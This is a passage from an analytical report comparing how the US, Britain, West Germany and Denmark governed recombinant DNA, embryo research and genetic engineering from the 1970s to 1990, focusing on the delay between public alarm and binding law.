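Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Universities lobbied for a single national standard, while environmental groups wanted cities to remain free to set stricter rules, as Cambridge had. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo on the milder bill by a House staff member named Zimmerman, describes a compromise that allowed a stricter local rule only if health or the environment required it. Zimmerman expected this to be the most contested part of the bill.

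In the same memo, Zimmerman blames the failures of 1977 mainly on the many amendments about procedure and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He was promoting a replacement bill and had reason to play down the substance of their objections. He also writes that nobody in the dispute had ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH guidelines. A statute would therefore have added enforcement and coverage of private companies, but hardly any new protection in the laboratories that did most of the work.

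Interim rules can remove the pressure for a law, because once most researchers follow them, a bill has less left to achieve but would burden its opponents just as much. According to Johnson, most companies had decided to follow the guidelines voluntarily, which removed much of the remaining reason to legislate. The threat of legislation probably also increased compliance, since Grace finds that scientists followed the guidelines partly to avoid government regulation.

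Pressure for a statute rose for about a year after the guidelines were released, then fell. Spivak suggests that their release drew Congress's attention because it showed that the technique had moved beyond theory. A working interim regime does not always prevent a statute. Britain passed one on embryo research even though it already had voluntary licensing. The American guidelines had an advantage because the main fear was of a physical hazard, which experiments could show to be small. If a laboratory worker had caught a recombinant disease in 1977, Congress might well have passed Kennedy's bill despite the guidelines.

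### Asilomar as a model

Berg came to be proud of Asilomar, though he admitted that "we bungled things". Fredrickson concluded that scientists who faced a theoretical risk had rightly paused and then gone ahead with caution. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. Walters thinks this delay was arguably reasonable, given how little anyone knew in 1975. Watson disagreed, and by 1977 was calling the whole affair "hopelessly overblown".

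The feared organisms never appeared, so the record cannot show whether the precautions would have stopped them. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. The episode does show that scientists could agree on a halt, keep to it and then relax the rules as evidence came in.

Critics object more to who made the rules than to the rules themselves. Science for the People argued, in an open letter that reached the conference on its third day, that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, criticised the choice of participants, the lack of public involvement and the narrow range of subjects. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Krimsky also complained,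 in a passage quoted by Grace, that the scientists considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses. That is slightly unfair, because they did warn in their final statement of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. But they offered little guidance on these problems, and controlling private companies became one of the main problems for Congress. Krimsky conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues.

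Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation of this kind can win public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust over the decades. Cambridge offers some support, since many residents first heard of the research when it was about to arrive in their city, and they were angry. Their anger faded after a group of residents examined the research themselves, which suggests that the public could have been involved earlier without stopping the science. Involving the public earlier would have taken time, and the NIH did not allow much. Spivak cites a complaint by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that only four months passed between the first wide discussion of the draft guidelines and their release.

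### What governed companies afterwards

After the bills failed, no federal law specific to recombinant DNA covered private laboratories. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to the NIH committee, which also wrote safety advice for large-scale production. This role was awkward because the committee met in public and the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed requiring private laboratories to at least notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on that bill either.

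Meanwhile, the NIH was narrowing the guidelines. In 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the organism used in about 80% of studies. Some scientists, including Baltimore, wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Maryland, New York and several towns passed laws that partly made up for the lack of a federal statute. Cambridge renewed its rules in 1981 and made firms share the cost of enforcing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for a standing biosafety committee.

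The federal government eventually relied on laws it already had. In 1977, officials had considered using a public health statute on communicable disease to extend the guidelines to everyone, but decided that this would set a bad precedent, though it would work legally. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the products of genetic engineering among existing agencies. Broadly, the Food and Drug Administration took drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture took crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and many other microbes. Several European countries wrote new laws for genetic engineering instead. By 1990, Fredrickson notes, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee meant to coordinate the agencies.

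To measure lags, this report dates the start of public alarm to no later than April 1975. By then newspapers had reported on Asilomar and the Senate had held its first hearing on the subject. The first binding national rule is harder to date. Existing laws covered products of the technique, and the framework that spelled this out arrived 11 years after the alarm. Laboratory research is a censored case, meaning that the wait for a binding rule had not ended by the last date observed. That wait had lasted almost four years when the revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, and more than 21 years by November 1996, when NIH was still proposing changes to how it oversaw research under the guidelines (NIH 1996).

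## A committee of inquiry followed by free votes: embryo research in Britain, 1978 to 1990

British embryo researchers also worked under voluntary rules at first, but Parliament passed a statute twelve years after the first IVF birth. Until then, no law limited what a scientist could do with a human embryo in a dish. Members of Parliament (MPs) voted heavily against the research in 1985 and heavily for it in 1990, so what the law allowed may have depended on when they decided.

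### Four years before an inquiry

Doctors and research funders were the first to react to Louise Brown's birth in 1978. According to Theodosiou and Johnson, the Medical Research Council had refused funding in 1971 because of doubts about safety, which began to ease only after a healthy baby was born. The council called for an "urgent" review of its policy in 1978 and agreed to fund IVF research in 1982, the year the government appointed the Warnock inquiry.

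Ministers seem to have felt little pressure to move sooner. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister when the inquiry began, told the Commons that nobody had been presenting petitions at the time and that "there was no press pressure" (Hansard, 1985). This is hard to reconcile with the 1984 statement by his superior, Norman Fowler, that public concern had prompted the inquiry. Clarke was crediting the government with foresight, so he may have exaggerated the calm. If he was right, though, the alarm began when the Warnock report was published in July 1984, and the wait for a binding rule was seven years instead of nine.

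### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

The government asked the committee to consider developments in human fertilisation and embryology, including their social, ethical and legal implications, and to recommend policies. The committee spent much of its two years hearing from people. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, counts submissions from nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field, 21 of them oral, and another 695 from the public. The contributors disagreed about the moral status of the embryo, and the committee never explained how it had weighed their submissions.

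Its report proposed a compromise. The embryo should have some protection in law, though less than a person has. Scientists could do research on embryos, and even create them for the purpose, but only with a licence and only for 14 days after fertilisation. Unlicensed use would be a crime.

In 1985 Clarke gave the Commons three reasons for choosing 14 days. By then an embryo in the body has either implanted in the womb or, like most embryos, been lost. Until about that time it can divide into twins, so it is not yet clearly one individual. Its nervous system has not begun to form, so as far as anyone can tell it feels no pain.

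None of this proved that day 14 was the right limit. The committee itself wrote that development is continuous, with no single stage at which, for biological reasons, an embryo must no longer be kept alive in the laboratory. The limit was a choice, and one advantage of setting it in days was that an inspector could check it.

Some MPs opposed the 14-day limit because they saw no moral difference between the fourteenth day and the fifteenth. Others expected scientists to ask for more time once Parliament had accepted embryo research in principle, and the geneticist Bob Williamson had said that a strict limit would hamper the study of how organs form. The committee was also divided. The MP Norman St John-Stevas told the Commons that seven of its 16 members basically shared the view that it was wrong to create embryos for experiments.

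### Hostile debates and the Powell bill

The Lords debated the report on 31 October 1984 and the Commons on 23 November. Most speakers in both chambers opposed embryo research, and many borrowed their arguments from the older dispute over abortion. The Earl of Halsbury called the research "murder in a moral sense".

On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill as a private member's bill, which is one proposed by a backbencher rather than the government. The bill would have made it a crime to create or possess an IVF embryo except to help a named woman bear a child. Two doctors would have had to apply to the Secretary of State for permission, which would have lasted four months and could have been extended by two.

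Powell asked MPs to assume that the research would produce useful knowledge, and to decide that the "moral, human and social cost" was still too high. He did not rest his case on religion or on a theory of when life begins. The opposing side concentrated on what families would lose. The MP Dafydd Wigley, whose son had died six weeks earlier, argued that the research was central to overcoming many genetic disorders.

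Campaigners collected two million signatures for a petition supporting the bill in under two months, which one MP called the largest number since the Chartist petitions for voting rights in the 1830s and 1840s. On 15 February 1985 MPs approved the bill at second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 238 to 66. Clarke and Fowler voted against it, though the government took no position.

St John-Stevas, who supported the bill, had warned during the debate that the real danger would come after second reading. Backbenchers' bills tend to fail at report stage, when the whole House considers amendments, because the House sets aside little time for them and opponents can use it up. He asked the government to promise extra time, as an earlier government had done for a bill on a similar issue. Powell's bill got through committee in March and reached report stage on 3 May. On 7 June it failed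 to secure extra time, and it went no further. MPs opposed to it had presented petitions with 4,065 signatures that day.

### Licensing without a law

The hostile debates also led to Britain's interim system of regulation. In November 1984 an official at the Medical Research Council wrote in an internal memo that Fowler was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was expected to ask the profession to regulate itself "urgently". Within a week, leaders of the council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had agreed to recommend the body that became the Voluntary Licensing Authority. It was operating by spring 1985.

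The authority combined lay members with representatives of the two organisations. It set ethical guidelines, and by October 1986 it had visited 24 IVF centres, according to a speech by the MP Peter Thurnham in Hansard. Its members expected the work to be short, but it lasted six years.

Researchers appear to have complied. Virginia Bottomley, a health minister, said in 1990 that the government knew of no embryo research in the country that lacked the authority's prior approval. The authority's record on fertility treatment was more disputed. Jo Richardson, a Labour MP who strongly supported embryo research, complained in a debate that the profession had proved unable to impose "objective controls on some of its members" (Hansard, 1988).

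The American guidelines on recombinant DNA had largely removed the pressure for a statute, but voluntary licensing of embryo research did not, because people who thought it wrong to destroy an embryo would object however safe the research was.

British researchers also had reasons to want a law. Without one, their work was legal, but any backbencher who won a chance to introduce a bill could make a new attempt to ban it. The authority itself asked for a statutory body to replace it.

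### How opinion moved

The scientists began lobbying before Powell introduced the bill. Three researchers at Cambridge, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had just started a five-year programme that a ban would have largely stopped. In November and December 1984 they wrote to politicians and newspapers, and they soon began working with the Birth Control Campaign, whose staff already knew how Parliament worked. The wider group founded a formal campaign, Progress, on 12 November 1985. Within a year it included 41 organisations, among them medical charities.

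The most effective argument for embryo research turned out to be the prevention of genetic disease. In the Marplan poll of April 1985, nearly half of those who opposed embryo research changed their minds when the question mentioned this purpose. The poll could not show whether they would keep the new opinion after hearing the other side, but campaigners learned from it what to talk about. In January 1988 the campaign group Progress sent every MP a briefing with five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap".

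The hope was that doctors could remove a cell from an IVF embryo a few days old, examine its genes, and transfer the embryo to the womb only if it was free of a genetic disorder. Couples at risk could then avoid choosing between an affected child and an abortion. Robert Edwards had shown in rabbits in 1968 that the principle worked, but hardly anyone pursued it in people during the 1970s. Tests during pregnancy were becoming available, and doctors found them simpler.

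Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the threat of a ban revived the idea of embryo testing. Their best evidence comes from Anne McLaren, a biologist on the Warnock committee. She drafted the report's two paragraphs on embryo testing, according to which it was unlikely to become feasible for "some considerable time". In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she co-wrote an article in *Nature* that described the ability to avoid transferring embryos with severe genetic abnormalities as "almost within the grasp of medical science". Powell also approved of embryo testing and challenged scientists to name the projects that his bill would stop. Two scientific meetings on embryo testing followed in late 1986.

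The argument is plausible, though Johnson was one of the Cambridge campaigners and is partly writing his own history. A new method of copying small amounts of DNA also arrived in those years and made testing easier. Johnson and his co-authors reply that interest had revived before the method could work on a single cell.

Embryo testing also divided Powell's supporters. The chairman of a lawyers' group that opposed abortion withdrew support for the bill because it would still have let doctors discard embryos with defects. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the eventual reversal to scientists presenting a united front while their religious opponents fragmented.

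### Consultation, a White Paper and two alternative clauses

Because the dispute over research had drawn attention away from the rest of the Warnock report, the government published a consultation document in December 1986 on the neglected questions, such as how to store eggs and embryos, what children could learn about donors, and what kind of body should issue licences. Seventy per cent of those who replied wanted a statutory authority. In November 1987 the government published a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans.

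The White Paper proposed that the future bill contain two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and the other permitting it under licence, and that MPs have a free vote. Ministers could then stay neutral without leaving the matter to another backbencher's bill. Government lawyers would draft both clauses, so the law would be workable whichever one MPs chose.

Ministers introduced the bill in the Lords two years later, in November 1989. Peers voted by almost three to one for the clause permitting embryo research. The government then tabled amendments in the Commons that would have restored the ban on research, so that MPs had the same choice.

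MPs debated embryo research on 23 April 1990 from just after 4 p.m. until 11 p.m. The division lists in Hansard show that they rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193 and, a quarter of an hour later, approved the clause permitting research by 362 to 189. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, voted against the ban, and the home secretary, David Waddington, voted for it. Secondary accounts give different totals for that night, probably because there were two votes.

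| Date | Question before the Commons | Votes against research | Votes for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Second reading of Powell's bill | 238 | 66 |
| October 1986 | Leave to introduce a similar bill | 229 | 129 |
| April 1990 | Amendment to ban research | 193 | 364 |
| April 1990 | Clause permitting licensed research | 189 | 362 |

The vote against research fell by only 45 between February 1985 and the first vote in April 1990, while the vote for it rose by almost 300. At least 50 MPs who had supported Powell's bill changed their minds and voted against the ban in 1990, including John Major, Douglas Hurd and Paddy Ashdown. But most of the 364 MPs who voted against the ban had not voted in the 1985 division, because they stayed away or were not yet in Parliament.

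Five days before the vote, a team led by Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancy after embryo testing. The couples involved were at risk of passing on a disease that affects boys, so the team identified the sex of their embryos and transferred only female ones. Winston later suggested that the news had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament.

The announcement probably had less effect than that. The Lords had already voted, the majority in the Commons was 171, and Clarke had told MPs three weeks earlier that such pregnancies were under way. The prospect of embryo testing mattered more, and campaigners had been promoting it for five years. Even at the end, the MP Ann Winterton argued that doctors could go on testing embryos under a ban. Clarke, by then health secretary, agreed that they could continue the new treatment but replied that Winston would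 say the earlier research had made it possible.

### A quick law from the same report

Parliament acted much faster on the Warnock report where it agreed. About a year after the report, it passed the *Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985*, which banned commercial agencies and advertising for surrogacy, in which a woman bears a child for someone else. Clarke recalled in Hansard (1990) that there had been "unanimous agreement" on it.

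The comparison is useful because the same committee, ministers and Parliament dealt with both surrogacy and embryo research. The surrogacy law passed quickly because few people would defend the agencies and because it was narrow. It left surrogacy itself legal, and the government had to return to the subject in its 1987 White Paper. An equally narrow law on embryos was possible in theory. In February 1985 Richardson suggested setting up a licensing authority at once, to give Parliament a "breathing space" before it wrote permanent rules. But any government bill on embryos would have given opponents of research a chance to amend it into a ban, and that winter they might well have succeeded.

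### Whether the delay improved the law

Clarke told the Commons in April 1990 that the bill had "benefited from the time that has elapsed", because each round of discussion had revealed more common ground. An earlier health minister, Tony Newton, had defended "steady, even slow, progress" as a way to avoid going too far on questions society had not settled. In 2007, Baroness Hooper cited the Act's long survival as proof that the preparation had been worthwhile.

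Clarke had reasons to be generous. He belonged to the government that had caused much of the delay, and the outcome suited him because he was, by his own description, "an enthusiastic supporter" of regulated embryo research.

The wait did little to improve the central rules. The 1984 report already contained the 14-day limit, the licences and the criminal penalties. The 1986 consultation helped with the neglected subjects, but it took only months. Peers made several of the most useful changes during the bill's last stages. They extended licensing to cover the hours when a sperm is still fertilising an egg, and they required clinics to consider the welfare of any child who might result. Parliament could have made the same changes to a bill in 1986.

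The wait had far more effect on the votes. A statute passed in 1985 would probably have banned embryo research, although fewer than half of all MPs voted on Powell's bill, and a government bill would have brought in many of the others. The best evidence that a ban would have passed is the vote of October 1986, when more MPs took part and the majority against research was still 100.

Opponents of research therefore had a serious complaint. Ken Hargreaves, who introduced the 1986 bill, said that a minority was thwarting "the will of Parliament". Sir Bernard Braine, who chaired the all-party pro-life group, told the Commons in 1990 that his side had won majorities "only to be frustrated" for six years. The government had not been obliged to give Powell's bill more time, but the Labour government of the 1960s had found time for a backbencher's bill on abortion, and refusing to do the same for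 Powell's helped those who wanted research to continue.

The delay hurt opponents of embryo research more because the research stayed legal in the meantime, so scientists could produce the results that eventually helped to win the vote. If research had been banned by default, the same delay would have helped opponents, since nobody in Britain could have shown what the research might achieve. The best defence of the delay is that by 1990 MPs knew much more about what they would give up by banning the research, and a ban in 1985 would have kept them from finding out.

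Whether the law was better for it depends on one's view of the embryo. Someone who thinks an embryo has the rights of a child will see five more years of killing, and Clarke conceded there would never be a consensus. The decision was at least easier to accept as fair. Almost twice as many MPs voted as in 1985, and Braine, who was about to lose, congratulated the government on allowing a free vote.

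Waiting caused problems for supporters of research too. Richardson thought the long debate had improved her own understanding, but called it "an anxious time" for scientists and infertile couples. Meanwhile, the law was unclear about the legal parents of some children born through the new treatments.

The changes of 2001 and 2008 left the Act's central permission in place. The lag from public alarm to settled law is therefore nine years, the same as the lag to the first binding rule.

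## A parliamentary inquiry and a court ruling: genetic engineering in West Germany, 1984 to 1990

British scientists benefited from the long wait for a statute because embryo research stayed legal in the meantime. West German chemical companies benefited in the same way from the wait for a law on genetic engineering until November 1989, when a court ruled that nobody could build or run a plant using the technology until parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament did so six months later, although ministers had been preparing the law for much longer.

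### Guidelines and an abandoned bill

The federal government adopted safety guidelines for recombinant DNA work in February 1978. *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, 2023), a history of how one of Germany's main research organisations handled the dispute over genetic engineering, describes them as a mixture of the American NIH guidelines and a British equivalent. A central safety commission, made up mostly of scientists, assessed proposed experiments. The guidelines bound only federally funded research, though companies later promised to follow them.

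In July 1978 the research ministry circulated a draft law that would have applied to everyone and punished some breaches with up to five years in prison. Research organisations replied that a law was premature and would infringe the constitutional freedom of research. The president of the Max Planck Society added that West Germany would be the first country with such a law, which might put its scientists at a disadvantage. The ministry shelved the draft in 1980 and announced in July 1981 that it saw no need for a law.

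Few non-specialists had followed the argument. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993), a study for the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), dates the wider public debate to 1984, when it was mainly about reproductive medicine and human genetics. Mid-1984 is a better starting date for public alarm than 1978. Newspapers printed some alarming articles in 1978 and a Bundestag committee held a public hearing, but by mid-1984 the full Bundestag was debating the subject too.

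### The Bundestag inquiry

In spring 1984 two opposition parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, each proposed a commission of inquiry, a body in which outside experts vote alongside members of parliament. The Greens wanted theirs to list measures for stopping genetic engineering experiments, with a few revocable exceptions, while the Social Democrats wanted theirs to study the technology's opportunities and risks. The governing parties agreed to a version of the Social Democrats' plan, and the Bundestag debated the joint motion on 29 June.

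According to Gill's *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik* (1991), the commission had nine members of parliament, only one of them a Green, and eight outsiders. Five of the outsiders were academics: a physician, a genetic engineer, a lawyer, a philosopher of science and a Catholic theologian. The other three came from the chemical workers' union, the pharmaceutical industry and the national medical association. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, a Social Democrat, chaired the commission.

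The commission met 55 times between 14 August 1984 and 19 December 1986, and its working groups met another 46 times. To protect its independence, it closed its sessions and most of its hearings to the public and kept its minutes confidential, although the Green member objected.

The commission delivered its report on 19 January 1987. The federal government's paper to parliament, *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (1989), counts almost 200 recommendations in it, while Gill counts 150. Industry and research bodies particularly disliked the recommendations to write the safety guidelines into law and to impose a five-year moratorium on releasing genetically modified microorganisms into the environment. At the second-last session, the Greens' member had presented a dissent that contradicted the majority on every main point. Most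 of the other members were indignant because they had made concessions to the Greens.

The Bundestag took two years and nine months to respond to the report. It debated it late at night, allowing each party ten minutes, then sent it to 13 committees. The committees accepted most of the recommendations but not the one on releases. The Bundestag passed its resolution on 26 October 1989, after the government had approved a bill.

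### The charge of a "non-decision"

Gill calls the inquiry a lesson in political "non-decision", meaning that parliament appeared to act while leaving the real choices to the government, industry and scientists. The Green member Erika Hickel had warned of this in June 1984, saying that politicians appoint commissions when they want to seem busy without changing anything. In the same debate, the Christian Democrat Hanna Neumeister spoke of overcoming resistance to new technology by winning public acceptance.

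The commission's working methods give the charge some support. It put off questions of value until the second half of 1986, when little time remained. One odd result was that the commission recorded no objection to genetic methods in animal production, although its staff reported that using gene transfer to boost one trait in a farm animal would damage the animal's general health. The commission also never properly compared genetic engineering with alternatives such as organic farming.

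Gill criticizes parliament for taking up genetic engineering so early. Activists and the press usually argue over an issue for years before it reaches parliament, so many groups help to define it. Here parliament defined the issue early on as one of "opportunities and risks", which left little room to ask whether the technology's goals were worth pursuing. Catenhusen saw the early timing as an advantage, because the two sides' positions had not yet hardened.

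Wolfgang van den Daele, the commission's philosopher of science, admitted that it had avoided deeper questions. He defended this as necessary to produce proposals that parliament might pass. Von Schwerin and colleagues support him on one important point, since they consider the inquiry the main reason that a statute returned to the agenda after ministers had abandoned it in 1981. They also credit the inquiry with taking critics' views into account and ending a period in which officials, companies and scientists had settled policy among themselves.

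Gill replies that citizens' groups, the state governments and the courts did more than the inquiry to bring about the statute. They certainly did more to set its pace, but the inquiry affected its scope. In May 1986 the cabinet asked the health ministry to look into a quick licensing rule for laboratories. Ministers later rejected such a narrow law, partly because the inquiry had called for a much broader one and they doubted that parliament would accept less.

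### The Hoechst ruling

Hoechst, a chemical company in the state of Hesse, wanted to produce human insulin by genetic engineering, and the state government needed a legal basis for approving the plant. It prompted the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, to bring industrial genetic engineering plants under the federal law on air pollution and other emissions. From 1 September 1988, companies needed a permit for such plants, and the public could take part in the permit procedure. Plants used only for research were exempt.

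At first, Gill writes, the authorities could not approve a single plant under the new procedure, because officials and companies had little relevant expertise and the public lodged many objections. Industry, which had opposed a special statute, then began to press for one.

A group of citizens then challenged the Hoechst plant in court. On 8 November 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported that Hesse's high administrative court had ordered the company to stop construction at once. The court held that such plants "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology.

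The court based its ruling on two principles of German constitutional law: the state must protect life and health, and parliament must make the essential decisions itself instead of leaving them to officials. The court held that passing a general law on emissions did not mean parliament had accepted the risks of genetic engineering, so a permit could not be based on that law.

Many German lawyers thought the court had reversed the usual rule, which is that people may do whatever no statute forbids and the state needs a statute to restrict them. In their view, the judges had turned a duty to protect citizens into a ban that no legislature had passed, and the same reasoning could block any risky new technology until parliament legislated on it. That January, the federal government had taken nearly the opposite position to the court's, writing that uncertainty about risks justified neither inaction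 nor a general ban. I find the critics' legal argument stronger, but the ruling did require elected representatives to decide whether the industry could go ahead.

### How far the bill had got

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1986 | The cabinet asks the health ministry to examine the case for legislation |
| January 1989 | The government calls a statute indispensable and publishes its main points |
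| April 1989 | The ministry circulates a draft |
| 12 July 1989 | The cabinet approves the bill |
| November 1989 | The court stops the Hoechst plant |
| January 1990 | A Bundestag committee holds three days of hearings |
| 29 March 1990 | The Bundestag passes the bill |
| 11 May 1990 | The Bundesrat approves it |
| 20 June 1990 | Date of the Genetic Engineering Act, which took effect in the middle of the year |

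The cabinet had approved the bill four months before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have started it. By January 1989 ministers had already settled that the bill would cover laboratories, factories and releases, and that the authorities would check work before it began. But passage was not yet assured. The Bundesrat's committees received about 1,000 proposed amendments, and both the research ministry and the environment minister had resisted a single act. The ruling gave the government a strong reason to settle these disputes quickly, and may have brought the law forward by some months, though hardly by years.

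European law had more influence earlier, when the German government cited two directives that the European Commission had proposed in May 1988 as a reason why guidelines were no longer enough. The directives imposed no deadline on the Bundestag's vote, since the member states adopted them only in April 1990.

The coming elections probably added some pressure. A federal election was due that winter, and unfinished German bills lapse at the end of a parliament. The Bundesrat approved the bill with the votes of the states led by Christian Democrats. Two days later the party lost an election in Lower Saxony, and with it its Bundesrat majority. In *Lernende Politik*, a study of German policy on genetic engineering, Bandelow (1999) attributes the original law to the circumstances of the moment and to political tactics. The dates fit that view, but they do not show that ministers hurried because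 of the elections.

### Who bears the cost of delay

While a legislature does nothing, the rules already in force determine who loses. In 1980 the research organisations needed only to get the bill shelved, because their work could continue without it. That delay put people who feared the technology at a disadvantage. The permit rule of 1988 shifted part of the disadvantage to companies, and the ruling of 1989 shifted much more. After the ruling, a company that hoped to sell insulin needed a statute soon, even one it disliked.

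The behaviour of companies and research institutes in 1989 supports this explanation. The bill would cover both, whereas the permit rule had not applied to research. Companies wanted a law quickly and accepted the extra paperwork, while the Max Planck Society still preferred the guidelines. Gloede and colleagues write that both science and industry came to accept legislation, but internal papers quoted by von Schwerin and colleagues suggest that scientists did so reluctantly. Money may explain some of the difference, since an observer from the Society remarked that for industry the law only meant paying for more lawyers.

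A ban by default will not always speed up a legislature. It did in West Germany, where the governing majority favoured the technology, the companies had influence and the bill was nearly ready. If the majority had been hostile or evenly split, opponents could have kept the ban in place just by prolonging the debate. The Greens had proposed something close to a default ban in 1984, a prohibition with exceptions, but the Bundestag rejected it.

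### The Act and its loosening in 1993

The Act required official checks before work began, and the checks were stricter for riskier work. Scientists only had to notify the authorities of the safest research, but for riskier work they needed one permit for each facility. They had to hold public hearings on releases into the environment but not on laboratory experiments. The authorities had to decide within fixed periods, which pleased both companies and scientists.

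Industry was fairly content at first, and in late 1990 company representatives told the research ministry that they valued the legal certainty and could manage the administrative work. Scientists were much less happy, and in April 1992 the Max Planck Society submitted more than 40 pages of complaints. A parliamentary committee took up many of them in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992). The committee's governing-party majority wanted to abolish the three-month wait before the safest research could begin in a new facility, replace permits with notification for the next level of risk, and accept laboratory notebooks instead of official forms.

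The committee was probably exaggerating when it warned that research and industry were leaving the country. Two of the industry experts at its own hearing had seen no current need to amend the Act, and von Schwerin and colleagues point out that genetic engineering was not much further advanced in other countries. The government nevertheless produced a looser version of the Act in 1993. Some amendment was coming anyway because parts of the Act did not match the European directives, so the need for a revision after three years does not necessarily mean that parliament had legislated too hastily.

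The first binding national rules came about three years after the public alarm of mid-1984, and they were narrow. The Bundesregierung lists a wastewater regulation of July 1987 that named work with recombinant microorganisms, and accident-prevention rules that took effect in early 1988 in the chemical industry and a few others. The permit requirement of September 1988, a little over four years after the alarm, went further, but it covered only industrial plants, and the Bundesrat expected a comprehensive law to replace it. The Act followed six years after the alarm. It counts as settled law because the campaign of 1991 to 1993 sought to ease the licensing system, not abolish it. The inquiry sat for 28 months of those six years, and the bill took ten months from the cabinet to the Bundesrat's approval.

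## Panels of ordinary citizens: Danish consensus conferences from 1987

In 1987 Denmark tried having a panel of lay citizens question specialists about genetic engineering in public, a format the Danes called a consensus conference. West Germany's inquiry into the same technology, held in the same years, seated politicians beside specialists and closed most of its meetings to the public. The Danish experience helps to separate how long a small group of citizens needs to reach a view from how long a parliament needs to change the law.

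### How a conference works

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986 to assess new technologies and stimulate public debate about them. The Board developed the consensus conference. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) explains that the Board adapted the method from American conferences, begun in 1977, at which experts assessed medical technologies. The Board replaced the experts on the panel with laypeople.

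Under a 1995 statute, the Board's directors chose its topics, though parliament and the government could suggest some. For each conference the Board appointed a planning committee of six to eight specialists, who had to make sure the panel heard from a fair range of disciplines. The Board also recruited the panel, aiming for a mixture of social backgrounds. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) gives the panel's usual size as 14 to 16 people, and *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko 2025) gives it as 12 to 16. A science journalist often wrote an introduction to the subject, which the planning committee had to approve before the panel received it.

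The panel then met for two preparatory weekends, during which its members wrote their questions and picked experts from the committee's list. The conference took three or four days. Experts spent about two of them answering the questions before an audience of journalists, interest groups and the public. The panel then withdrew for roughly 24 hours to write a report that all its members could accept, which the organisers sent to parliament and the press. For example, the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) records a meeting in a Copenhagen theatre from 22 to 25 September 1995. The Board published the panel's conclusions in October.

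The Danish Board of Technology generally allowed about 12 months for a consensus conference, according to *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999). Panel members spent only about eight days of that time together. Most of the rest was spent on organisation, which can be done faster, since France arranged its first conference in six months.

*Consensus conference*, a guide by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, rates the cost of a conference as high because organisers need a trained facilitator and a large venue. The Board's state grant for 2011 was 10.5 million kroner, or roughly $2 million. The grant also paid for many other activities, so a single conference probably cost a small part of it.

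### A ban before the first panel

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament had already passed Denmark's strict law on the subject in 1986.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1985 | An official committee publishes two draft laws |
| April 1986 | Parliament holds its first reading of the gene technology bills |
| June 1986 | Parliament passes the Environment and Gene Technology Act |
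| November 1986 | The government proposes a biotechnology research programme |
| 1987 | The Board holds the first consensus conference |
| 1987 to 1990 | Parliament pays for a public information campaign |
| May 1989 | Parliament eases the rules for large-scale experiments |
| 1990 | Researchers carry out the first field trials, with two kinds of sugar beet |
| June 1991 | A new Act replaces the ban on releases with a system of approvals |

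Campaign groups began the Danish debate about gene technology, which was intense for three or four years before the Act. The official committee's report, *Genteknologi og sikkerhed* ("Gene technology and safety"), contained one draft law for research and another for production. At the first reading, members of Folketinget, the Danish parliament, heard that companies and researchers wanted rules too.

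With practically every party supporting the bill, the legislative stage was very short. As environment minister, Christensen (1988) told parliament in *Redegørelse af 14/1 87 om loven om miljø og genteknologi* that the bill had taken effect little more than two months after it was introduced.

The Act banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment, though the minister could allow it "in special cases", as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported. Factories could use such organisms with official approval. Parliament chose a ban because nobody had any experience of releases or systematic knowledge of their effects. It also wrote into the Act a requirement to revise it in the 1990–1991 session, so that members could judge how it had worked. This is close to what David Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision.

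Toft's *Denmark* (1996) explains that legislation alone could not win public trust, so parliament funded the information campaign. A committee of Folketinget proposed 3 million kroner for information and technology assessment in 1987, which the Board would administer. The first conference took place that year, so the lay panel was deliberating about a technology whose main rules already existed. Broader public argument did help to produce the ban, but it had gone on for years in the press and among campaigners, without a selected panel.

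The panel may have influenced Parliament's later decision not to fund gene technology in animals as part of a research programme. The programme was probably the one the government had proposed in November 1986, for which it set aside 500 million kroner over four years.

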